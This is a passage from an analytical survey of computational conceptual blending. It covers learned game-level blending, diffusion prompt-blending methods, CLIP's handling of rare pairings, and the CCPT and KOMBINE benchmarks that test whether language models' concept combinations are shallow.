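Recombining trained models is a more direct route from learning to blending. Guzdial and Riedl (2016), in *Learning to Blend Computer Game Levels*, note that a blending system is only as good as its knowledge base, which experts often have to revise repeatedly. Their system learns its knowledge from videos of people playing *Super Mario Bros.*

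1. It finds the game's building blocks and characters in each frame, joins frames into short sections of a level, and groups similar sections.
2. For each group, it learns how likely one shape is to appear at a given position relative to another. For example, enemies called goombas often stand on the ground.
3. To blend two groups, it matches relations that have similar probabilities and directions. If "goomba above ground" matches "squid above sea block", then goombas correspond to squids and ground to sea blocks.
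4. It keeps the correspondences that suit a chosen target and uses them to change one model into a blend, which can then generate new levels.

The probabilities play the same role as the hand-set priorities used for the houseboat. They also let the system rate a level without a separate scoring formula. In a study with 75 players, these ratings correlated fairly well with the players' rankings of how Mario-like the levels were (0.61), but hardly at all with their rankings of creativity (−0.16).

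Guzdial and Riedl tested the blends on two levels from a later Mario game that mix elements from different kinds of level. The blended models assigned these levels higher probabilities than the unblended ones did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system had already used the same two levels to choose which models to blend and what the result should contain. The levels therefore helped guide the blending, as the description of a winged horse did for Divago.

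Guzdial and Riedl's system needed few labels. People had to supply nine videos, a fan-made set of images of the game's elements, and the target level. Guzdial and Riedl labelled the learned models by hand as "castle", "underwater" or "overworld", but only to build other models for comparison. By contrast, in *A Pig, an Angel and a Cactus Walk Into a Blender*, Cunha, Gonçalves and colleagues (2017) asked nine people to draw a pig, an angel and a cactus, name the parts and list the relations between them before the program could blend anything.

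Because the labels were missing, the system had information about where lava tends to appear but not about what it does to Mario, so one generated level has lava in place of solid ground.

Guzdial and Riedl later extended the approach to neural networks, combining weighted parts of a trained network into a new network for a task with few examples. The method needs those examples to indicate what the new combination should be.

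### Blending in image generators

An image generator based on diffusion starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into vectors, which guide every step. Someone who wants to blend two concepts can therefore intervene at several points. Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared four methods, none of which requires further training:

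- Interpolating: average the vectors of the two prompts and use the result throughout.
- Switching: start with one prompt and change to the other partway through. The first tends to determine the overall shape and the second the details.
- Alternating: use one prompt at even steps and the other at odd steps.
- Splitting the layers: at each step, the network first compresses the image and then rebuilds it. Give the first prompt to the compressing layers and the second to the rebuilding ones.

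Only interpolation ignores the order of the prompts. With the other methods, combining "peacock" and "eagle" can give a peacock with an eagle's beak or an eagle with a peacock's plumage, depending on which comes first. Prompt order therefore has an effect similar to the choice of head and modifier in a phrase.

One hundred people ranked the four results for each of 22 pairs, from 1 (best) to 4. The table gives the average ranks.

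| Kind of pair | Interpolating | Switching | Alternating | Splitting layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar things, such as lion and cat | 2.24 | 2.23 | 2.54 | 2.99 |
| Different things, such as turtle and broccoli | 2.76 | 2.27 | 2.35 | 2.62 |
| Compound words, such as "tea" and "pot" | 2.79 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.38 |
| A portrait and a famous painting | 3.23 | 2.52 | 1.82 | 2.43 |
| Two landmarks | 2.90 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.52 |
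| All pairs | 2.75 | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.60 |

Interpolation, the method closest to simple vector averaging, ranked last overall. Its average rank came close to the best only for pairs of similar things. Olearo and colleagues explain that a point between two prompts is not guaranteed to correspond to a meaningful image. Averaging "car" and "lego bricks", for example, produced a nearly ordinary car.

The differences between methods are small compared with the differences between pairs. Interpolation had an average rank of 1.44 for turtle and broccoli, the best of any method on any pair, but 3.44 for rocket and carrot. Each method supplied only one image per pair, so another set of pairs might change the order of the methods. The researchers also picked the most appealing of ten images for each method. A ranking cannot show whether any of the four images was a good blend, because one has to come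 first even if all are poor.

Some of the blends had little shared structure. Alternating between "tea" and "pot" produced an image that simply contained both. Others included content that was in neither prompt. Several methods put van Gogh's face in a portrait in the style of *Starry Night*, presumably because the training data included many of his self-portraits. Splitting the layers between "bull" and "pit" produced something like a pit bull, although neither prompt mentioned a dog. Olearo and colleagues found this surprising, but the model may have learned the association from captions about pit bulls. A generator that draws a good houseboat may also be reproducing photographs of houseboats, so a fair test of combination needs pairs that are missing or rare in the training data.

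All of these images came from Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022. *FreeBlend* (2025) uses a somewhat newer version of the model and interpolates between images instead of prompts. It reports better results than earlier methods on 380 pairs of concepts, but its main measure is an automatic score for how similar the blend is to both originals. A picture of the two things side by side might also score well.

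### Common and uncommon pairings

Two studies from 2025 test how training data affects new combinations of concepts in CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses a CLIP text encoder.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched standard test sets for photographs whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. When the task was to find the right photograph for a caption, CLIP did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. How often each object had appeared on its own predicted success. They averaged the frequencies with the geometric mean, which for two objects is

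√(f₁ · f₂)

An object with a million training examples and another with a hundred have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with 10,000 examples each. The rare object therefore limits how well the two can be combined, and Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often objects appear in the training data.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing matters too. They measured it with pointwise mutual information:

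PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

Suppose "house" appears in 2% of captions and "boat" in 1%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.02%. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is positive; at 0.002%, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is negative. Because the measure divides by the frequency of each word, a low value means the pairing is unusual, even if both words are common.

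Qu and Xie generated images of 200,000 pairs of objects and tested whether CLIP could identify one of the two objects. Accuracy rose steadily with PMI (a correlation of 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Larger models narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points. The image generator might have drawn low-PMI pairs less clearly, but pasting a small picture of an unrelated object into real photographs had a similar effect, with a gap of 10 points.

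The studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right photograph was among the first ten results, which is more forgiving than naming one object correctly. They also counted a combination of three objects as new even if each pair had appeared together. CLIP can probably handle new combinations of well-known objects, but less accurately when the pairing is unusual, and blending depends on unusual pairings more than most tasks do.

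*RADIANCE* (2026) describes how image generators can drop a rare attribute even when they can draw each part separately. A model asked for a dolphin with thorns may draw something closer to an ordinary dolphin, because ordinary dolphins were so common in its training data. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method that aims to correct this by comparing the full prompt with one reduced to its nouns, such as "a frog and a lizard" in place of a hairy frog on a spotted lizard. The method works less well for abstract words like "aura".

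*SEDGE* (2026) reports errors in several recent generators, including a peacock that touches an ice cream instead of eating it. The paper's own, much smaller model did about as well as GPT-5.2. All three works promote new methods, so their authors had a reason to look for failures. Newer generators may also make fewer of these errors.

Whether a model can combine concepts also depends on how far the combination lies from its training data. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment with coloured digits in which a small model could draw a digit on a new background colour between those it had learned. On a white background, far outside that range, the image broke down into speckles.

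### Captions, filters and generated examples

Learned systems still depend on prepared inputs, but much of the preparation now happens before anyone chooses two concepts to blend. Coverage, one of the conditions for a well-formed knowledge base, depends on how many images show an object and how often captions mention it with other objects. Wiedemer and colleagues found that captions leave out many background objects, so even a picture of two objects rarely seen together may not teach a model to connect their names.

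Training data is also filtered. LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images with captions, excludes pairs whose image and text CLIP scored as too poorly matched. If CLIP is less accurate for unusual pairings, this filter may have unintentionally removed a disproportionate number of the examples that would have helped later models combine concepts in unusual ways.

The training data for image generators is less tailored to particular results. The people who wrote captions for LAION-400M's images were not trying to produce a successful houseboat blend, whereas the people who wrote the two logical specifications were. The objection that the person encoding the knowledge does the creative work is therefore weaker for image generators, at least when the combination is absent from their training data.

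Researchers can also design training data to help models combine concepts, but the benefit may be narrow. When Qu and Xie trained CLIP further on photographs with objects pasted in, the accuracy gap on such photographs fell from 10 points to 1. On their generated images, unusual pairings had almost the same effect after this training as after training on unedited photographs.

*Preserve-and-Compose Training for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) goes further by having language models write much of the data. The task is to find a picture that matches a given one except for a requested change. From 313,240 images, the method produces 856,089 examples, each with an instruction and a caption for the desired result. A program creates some of these by replacing words in existing captions, such as changing "red" to "blue". People still chose which attributes the replacements would change, including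 colour, material, pattern and number.

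## Are language models' combinations shallow?

Given only the words "house" and "boat", a language model can combine the two concepts, supplying the residents, hulls and moorings that people had to write down for earlier programs. Its answer may still be shallow, listing properties side by side or restating one input without any structure that fits both. Fluent wording can hide this, so a test needs signs that a judge can check.

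| Sign of shallowness | Example for "house" and "boat" | What a judge has to check |
|---|---|---|
| One part already has the supposedly new property | The new property of a houseboat is that it floats | How strongly each part has the property |
| The properties stand side by side | It has bedrooms, and it has a hull | Whether any single property draws on both inputs |
| The shared abstraction fits only one input | Both are vehicles that carry people | Whether the abstraction is true of each input |
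| Different models give the same answer | Every model proposes a floating hotel | How many properties the answers share |

Agreement between models is the weakest sign that their combinations are shallow. If most people who combined a house and a boat came up with a houseboat, the idea would be unoriginal but still a well-made blend.

### Building phrases with new properties

Song and colleagues tested whether models can produce properties that neither part of a combination already has. To build their dataset, CCPT (Conceptual Combination with Property Type), they started with about 51 million sentences from books, news, Reddit and other sources that compare things using "like" or "as". They removed phrases already listed in ConceptNet, had a language model suggest properties for the rest, and paid annotators to classify them. Each of the dataset's 12,315 items has a phrase, a property and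 the property's type. Of these properties, 8,201 are inherited, 2,501 are emergent and 1,613 are cancelled.

The pairings are unusual. In Google's collection of digitised books, the two words of a typical phrase appear together about half as often as they would by chance (an average pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of −1.03, using base-2 logarithms). The words of a typical two-word entry in ConceptNet appear together about 55 times as often as they would by chance (5.78).

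The dataset supports three tasks:

- Property induction: name an emergent or cancelled property of a given phrase, such as "unstable" for "an apple on a toothpick".
- Noun phrase completion: add a modifier to a noun so that the phrase has a given emergent property.
- Type prediction: say whether a given property is inherited, emergent, cancelled or unrelated.

For the first two tasks, a judge rates how strongly the phrase, the head noun and the modifier each have the property, on a scale from 0 to 1. The emergence score is

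E = max( R(phrase) − max(R(head), R(modifier)), 0 )

Suppose the task is to make an apple rare. If the judge rates rarity at 0.1 for "apple", 0.2 for "blue" and 0.9 for "blue apple", the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A "scarce apple" is also rare, but it scores about 0 because "scarce" already means rare. The formula therefore penalises the first sign in the table.

GPT-4o was the main judge, and its ratings correlated well with people's (0.85 on 300 pairs). The table gives average emergence scores, multiplied by 100.

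| | Naming an emergent property | Building a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| People | 49.2 | 38.0 |
| Answers in the dataset | 58.4 | 59.9 |

Song and colleagues write that no model scored above 27 at building phrases, but o1 scored 32.6 in their table. Every model still did worse than people. GPT-4o's phrases usually had the required property (an average rating of 69.8), but one part of the phrase also had it to a large extent (53.1). For the dataset's own phrases, the average ratings were 87.2 for the phrase and 27.5 for the part.

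The comparison between models and students favors the students, because Song and colleagues report the best result from the one to three students who completed each test sheet but average the models' scores. When they took the best of five attempts from each model, GPT-4o scored 38.9, o1-mini 44.0 and o1 49.7, all above the students' 38.0. The models could therefore produce phrases with emergent properties, but not reliably, and the judge had to pick out the good ones.

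GPT-4o was also poor at recognising emergent properties. It predicted the right type for 56.4% of properties, compared with 81% for people, and it labelled 59.6% of inherited properties as emergent. A program that relied on GPT-4o to check its inventions would have counted many inherited properties as new. But people also find the category unclear. The annotators' agreement on candidates for emergent properties was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

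All of these models date from 2024, so the results describe an earlier stage of the technology.

### Whether added associations helped

Song and colleagues also tried to improve the models with a procedure based on spreading activation. It starts with the two concepts, retrieves related ones, discards those that seem irrelevant, and repeats this up to five times before the model answers. The related concepts can come from ConceptNet, the model itself, or both, which allows a direct comparison of explicit and learned knowledge.

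| Emergence score for phrases | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Model's own associations | ConceptNet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.1 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.5 | 26.5 | 23.3 | 22.4 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 26.9 | 26.8 |

Associations raised the scores of Llama and GPT-4o by about five or six points but slightly lowered Qwen's. With ConceptNet, Qwen chose modifiers that had the property less strongly (47.3 instead of 54.6), but the property weakened even more in its phrases (66.1 instead of 75.5). Song and colleagues did not run the procedure on the other three models, including o1, which had the best score without it.

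Even GPT-4o's gain is uncertain. When people rated a sample of 30 items, adding ConceptNet made almost no difference (20.2, against 20.4 for the plain prompt), although using both sources raised the score to 29.6. The benefit was clearer for naming cancelled properties, where either source alone raised every model's score by 5 to 12 points.

The results of building phrases with ConceptNet's associations and with the model's own never differed by more than 1.4 points. So where the procedure helped, the benefit probably came from searching for related concepts, and it hardly mattered whether those concepts were stored as explicit statements.

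### KOMBINE

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) describes KOMBINE, a benchmark that tests much newer models. The October 2026 version of the paper covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark uses 283 well-known entities from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, and pairs entities from different domains, such as the blue whale and the mattress. Each model attempts three tasks.

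In the association task, Claude Opus 5 links two entities through a chain of true statements. For example, it linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", a radio hit about Vincent van Gogh, who painted the swirling sky of *The Starry Night*.

In the analogy task, the model describes both entities with the same sequence of relations, then uses the match to invent something. For example, Claude Fable 5 matched a whale, whose skin hosts barnacles, with a mattress, whose cover hosts dust mites. Since vacuum cleaners remove dust mites, it invented a drone that removes barnacles.

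In the blending task, the model names a generic space (the abstract structure that both inputs share) and describes a new concept in four to six statements. It labels each statement as coming from one input, both, or neither. When Claude Opus 4.5 blended Adam Smith with bacteria, its generic space was a set of independent agents whose local signals produce order without central control, and its blend was a "market colony" that evolves its own rules of exchange.

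A blend receives six scores. The most important is validity, which requires the generic space to be specific and true of both inputs. Surprise measures how far the generic space g is from the inputs u and v, using a distance d between text vectors:

S(g) = ½ · ( d(u, g) + d(v, g) )

Originality measures how far g is from the closest answers that other models gave for the same pair. The invented concept is then scored separately for originality, coherence and integration. Integration has three levels. At the lowest, both inputs contribute something, but separately. At the middle level, at least one property draws on both inputs, and at the highest, the blend also has an emergent property. Schapiro and colleagues call the lowest level "single-scope", which means something different in Fauconnier and Turner's theory. If the generic space is invalid, all six scores are zero.

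The table gives the percentage of valid results for each task.

| | Association | Analogy | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0 | 70.0 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4 | 86.7 | 56.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Phi-4 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Average of 35 models | 59.0 | 53.4 | 43.4 |
| People | 22.1 | 32.9 | 12.8 |

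Blending was the hardest task on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at it than at the other two tasks. Small differences between models mean little. The blending scores differ in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests that each model was tested on about 30 pairs, so a ten-point gap would amount to three pairs.

A valid generic space also does not guarantee an integrated blend. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid generic spaces equally often, but GPT-5.6 Sol earned 76.7% of the available points for integration and Gemini earned 55.0%. More of Gemini's blends therefore set properties side by side or lacked an emergent property.

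Once a model had a valid generic space, its blend was coherent 97.1% of the time. Schapiro and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to find the shared abstraction, a difficulty they call an "abstraction bottleneck". They suggest that models may lack the bodily experience that people draw on. They also suggest that an analogy can describe one input in terms the other already supplies, whereas a generic space needs a new description that covers both.

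### Photosynthesis and bread

Pairing photosynthesis with bread dough shows how a generic space can go wrong. In photosynthesis, a plant uses light to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar, and gives off oxygen. In bread dough, yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and the gas makes the dough rise.

| Proposed generic space | Photosynthesis | Bread | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1: a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange | Does not fit, since gas exchange does not create a leaf's air spaces | Fits | Invalid |
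| GPT-5.6 Sol: energy conversion in a porous structure, controlled by its gas spaces | Fits | Does not fit, since the gas spaces result from the conversion | Invalid |
| Claude Opus 4.6: an activating agent makes an inert substance rise into a structured, energy-rich product | Fits loosely | Fits | Valid |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the only leading model whose answer the judges accepted, but a stricter judge could have rejected it for much the same reason the judges rejected Claude Fable 5.1's. Light does activate photosynthesis, and sugar is rich in energy, but nothing rises except in the loose sense that plants grow.

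Both inputs fit a simpler abstraction, in which a living thing turns one substance into another and gives off a gas. But the instructions call for an uncommon generic space "few would think to name", which discourages simple answers. Each added detail makes the abstraction more distinctive but also more likely to be false of one input. Some of the failures may therefore come from attempts at originality rather than from an inability to abstract. Rerunning the test without the reward for originality would help separate the two explanations.

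### How much the inventions overlap

Schapiro and colleagues also compared the models' inventions with each other. The analogies and blends produced 2,070 concepts with 7,868 properties. The researchers counted two properties as the same if their vectors were more similar than those of 99% of all property pairs.

By this measure, 19.9% of the concepts shared at least two properties with another model's concept for the same pair. The figure was 37.3% for blends and 2.6% for analogies. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both combined opera and documentary film into an opera that includes archival footage and takes its melodies from speech. Models from the same provider overlapped more often than models from different providers (9.3% against 4.1%).

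This is less uniformity than "one in five" suggests, because each concept had 34 other models to match. If it had a 0.65% chance of overlapping with each of them, and these chances were independent, it would still overlap with at least one about 20% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0065)³⁴ ≈ 0.20

The inputs also limit the possible blends. Almost any blend of opera and documentary film will have singing and real events, so some overlap comes from doing the task properly. Schapiro and colleagues report no overlap rate for people, so we can't say that models are unusually alike. But models from the same provider overlap more than models from different providers, even though they all face the same inputs, so the additional overlap probably comes from similar training.

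### Weighing the case for shallowness

The argument that models combine concepts only superficially has three premises:

- A combination with any depth needs an abstraction that fits both inputs.
- Models usually fail to find one.
- Their inventions resemble each other.

The premise about abstraction is too strong as a general rule. Hedblom and colleagues' coffee cup, for example, makes sense without an abstraction. KOMBINE gives a blend no credit if its generic space fails, however good the invention is. The scores therefore measure success only at the kind of combination that Fauconnier and Turner describe.

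On average, language models fail to find a valid generic space for most pairs, but the best models usually succeed. GPT-6 Astra found one for 73.3% of pairs, while the average includes small or old models such as Phi-4 and GPT-4o mini, which did so for 6.7% and 16.7%. Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's models improved from 33.3% with GPT-4.1 to 83.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 50.0%, the same as Claude Opus 4.5.

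The resemblance between inventions has the weaknesses already described, and it bears on originality more than on depth.

The opposing argument also has three premises:

- Some model solved every pair, so no pair was beyond current models.
- Nearly all blends were coherent once the generic space was valid.
- People did worse at the same tasks.

Every pair had at least one accepted answer, but this is weak evidence that models solved the pairs with very few accepted answers, such as photosynthesis and bread. Suppose all 35 models gave faulty answers to a pair, and the judges wrongly accepted 10% of such answers. The chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.9³⁵, or about 97%.

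The coherence figure covers only pairs on which a model had already succeeded, which may have been the easier ones. Each judge also assessed the generic space and the blend's coherence in a single reply, so a favorable assessment of one could have influenced the other.

The human comparison also has problems. Schapiro and colleagues recruited 120 English-speaking adults online and kept 75 after screening for AI use. Each participant attempted five pairs per task, and skipped pairs counted as zero. Participants had to build chains of short statements in an unfamiliar format after one worked example and a practice item. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that scientists and artists might do better. We can therefore say that leading models beat ordinary volunteers at this exercise, but not that they beat people who combine ideas for a living. Even against these volunteers, Phi-4 scored lower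 on blending and Kimi K2 scored lower on analogy.

The results from human participants also conflict. People outscored every model at producing emergent properties in the CCPT experiments, but earned only 1.3% of the available points for integration in KOMBINE. The models in KOMBINE are mostly newer, but the tasks and participants also differ, so the reversal can't be attributed to model progress alone.

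### How far to trust the judges

Language models judged all of these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the facts in associations and analogies, and a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, o3 and GPT-5.4 made the other judgements. To check the panel, one of the paper's authors rated 60 items without knowing which model had produced them or what the panel had decided. The author agreed with the panel's majority on 66% of 150 judgements, and on 75% of the 96 where the panel was unanimous. The author therefore agreed with the majority on only about half of the 54 judgements where the panel was split.

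Such errors affect the percentages more than the ranking. When Schapiro and colleagues kept only the items on which the judges were unanimous, the order of the models stayed nearly the same (a correlation of 0.945 across 21 models). But a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient would leave the order intact and still give the wrong percentage of valid blends, so the 43.4% is best read as a rough figure. One author's ratings are also a weak check on the panel, and ratings from several independent people would be much better.

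The comparison with people is more prone to bias because the judges may prefer text that resembles their own. People tended to use plain relations such as "is" and "leads to", while models wrote "regulates" or "converts". The judges' instructions do not identify the author, but the style could still influence the judges. Nobody has tested how much of the gap this explains, although the bias would have to be very large to account for the difference between 12.8% and 73.3%.

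### What creativity tests measure

KOMBINE's surprise and originality scores use distances between text vectors, as do several older tests of creativity. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) examined four such tests on 55 language models. In the best known, the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker tries to name ten nouns as different from each other as possible.

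A high score on the test does not require much creativity. A simple algorithm that keeps picking distant words scored 94.1, compared with averages of 81.1 for models and 78.4 for people. GPT-5.4, the top-scoring model, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. None of the tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended questions would be.

The Divergent Association Task, however, predicted performance on three creative writing benchmarks, even after the researchers removed the effect of general ability. Its correlations with them were 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61 before this adjustment and 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68 after it. Another test, the Remote Associates Test, asks for one word that goes with three others, as "ice" goes with "cream", "skate" and "water". Its correlation with KOMBINE fell from 0.58 to 0.14 after the same adjustment, so that correlation mostly reflected general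 ability. No single test predicted every kind of creativity.

This criticism applies to only part of KOMBINE. Distances determine surprise and originality, but the judges don't use them to decide whether a generic space fits both inputs. Since an invalid generic space sets everything else to zero, validity strongly affects the ranking. KOMBINE also correlates at 0.61 with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so general ability accounts for roughly 37% of the variation between models (0.61² ≈ 0.37). That isn't necessarily a flaw, because blending photosynthesis with bread requires knowing how both work, but it means a high score alone doesn't show a separate talent for combination.

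### Proofs and research work

Mathematics provides a stricter check than any panel of judges. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

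In early December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nontrivial part of that space into itself. The answer is no. The site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026).

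The second proof is particularly relevant because it constructs a counterexample, an operator that meets all the conditions in the problem but leaves no such part of the space in place. Listing these properties would not be enough, since the proof has to show that one operator has all of them. Mathematicians had looked for an answer for decades, so the model could not simply have recalled one. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only combine ideas superficially.

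This example is weaker evidence of how often language models do better, or of how they handle concepts outside mathematics. A proof checker confirms that the steps are correct, but not where the ideas came from or whether the model combined concepts to reach them. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis for much of the way. Mathematics supplies exact definitions and a precise goal, which everyday blends lack. A system can discard any number of failed proofs because the checker will identify a correct one, but there is no comparable test for whether a blend such as "houseboat" is good.

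Models look less capable when tested on research work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests them on its own everyday tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leading models averaged 65% on the grading rubric, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

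Epoch AI's article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the group's standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

Reusing ideas resembles the overlap in KOMBINE, but the tasks did not specifically ask for new combinations, and reusing a sound idea is often good research practice. The reliance on first attempts may be stronger evidence of shallowness. In the CCPT experiments, choosing the best of five answers raised o1's score for building phrases from 32.6 to 49.7, so a model that keeps its first idea may miss a better one it could have produced.

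Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This adds to the doubts about using language models to compare people with models, although KOMBINE's judges assessed other models' answers as well as their own.

### What the models receive

In its blending task, KOMBINE gives a model the names of two concepts but no descriptions. The model has to recall what photosynthesis and bread are, select the relevant facts and express them at a suitable level of detail. Eppe and colleagues, by contrast, had to write 22 elements for the house and the boat before their program could begin. Nobody encoded KOMBINE's concepts for the task, so the objection that the person encoding the concepts does the creative work doesn't apply to those inputs.

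The model now chooses the level of detail, but the choice is still difficult. "A porous carbohydrate structure" is too specific to cover photosynthesis, while the instructions rule out "both involve change" as too vague. The person who encoded the houseboat had to make the same kind of choice in advance.

People still prepare the procedure that the language model follows. The instructions explain what a blend is, require a generic space, provide the labels for each statement, and warn against listing properties side by side. They also include two worked examples, a cyborg (organism and machine) and a "liquid franchise" (democracy and banking). The model therefore fills in a fixed schema, as in the hybrid systems. Schapiro and colleagues report no results for a bare request to combine two concepts, so we cannot tell how much the models' scores depend on these instructions.

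The choice of entities also helps the models. Each entity has pages on at least 78 Wikimedia sites, such as Wikipedia's language editions, whereas the median for a random Wikidata entity is zero. The models were therefore probably trained on a great deal of text about every input. Repeating the test with obscure entities, with and without a short description of each, would measure how much models still depend on what people have written about a concept.
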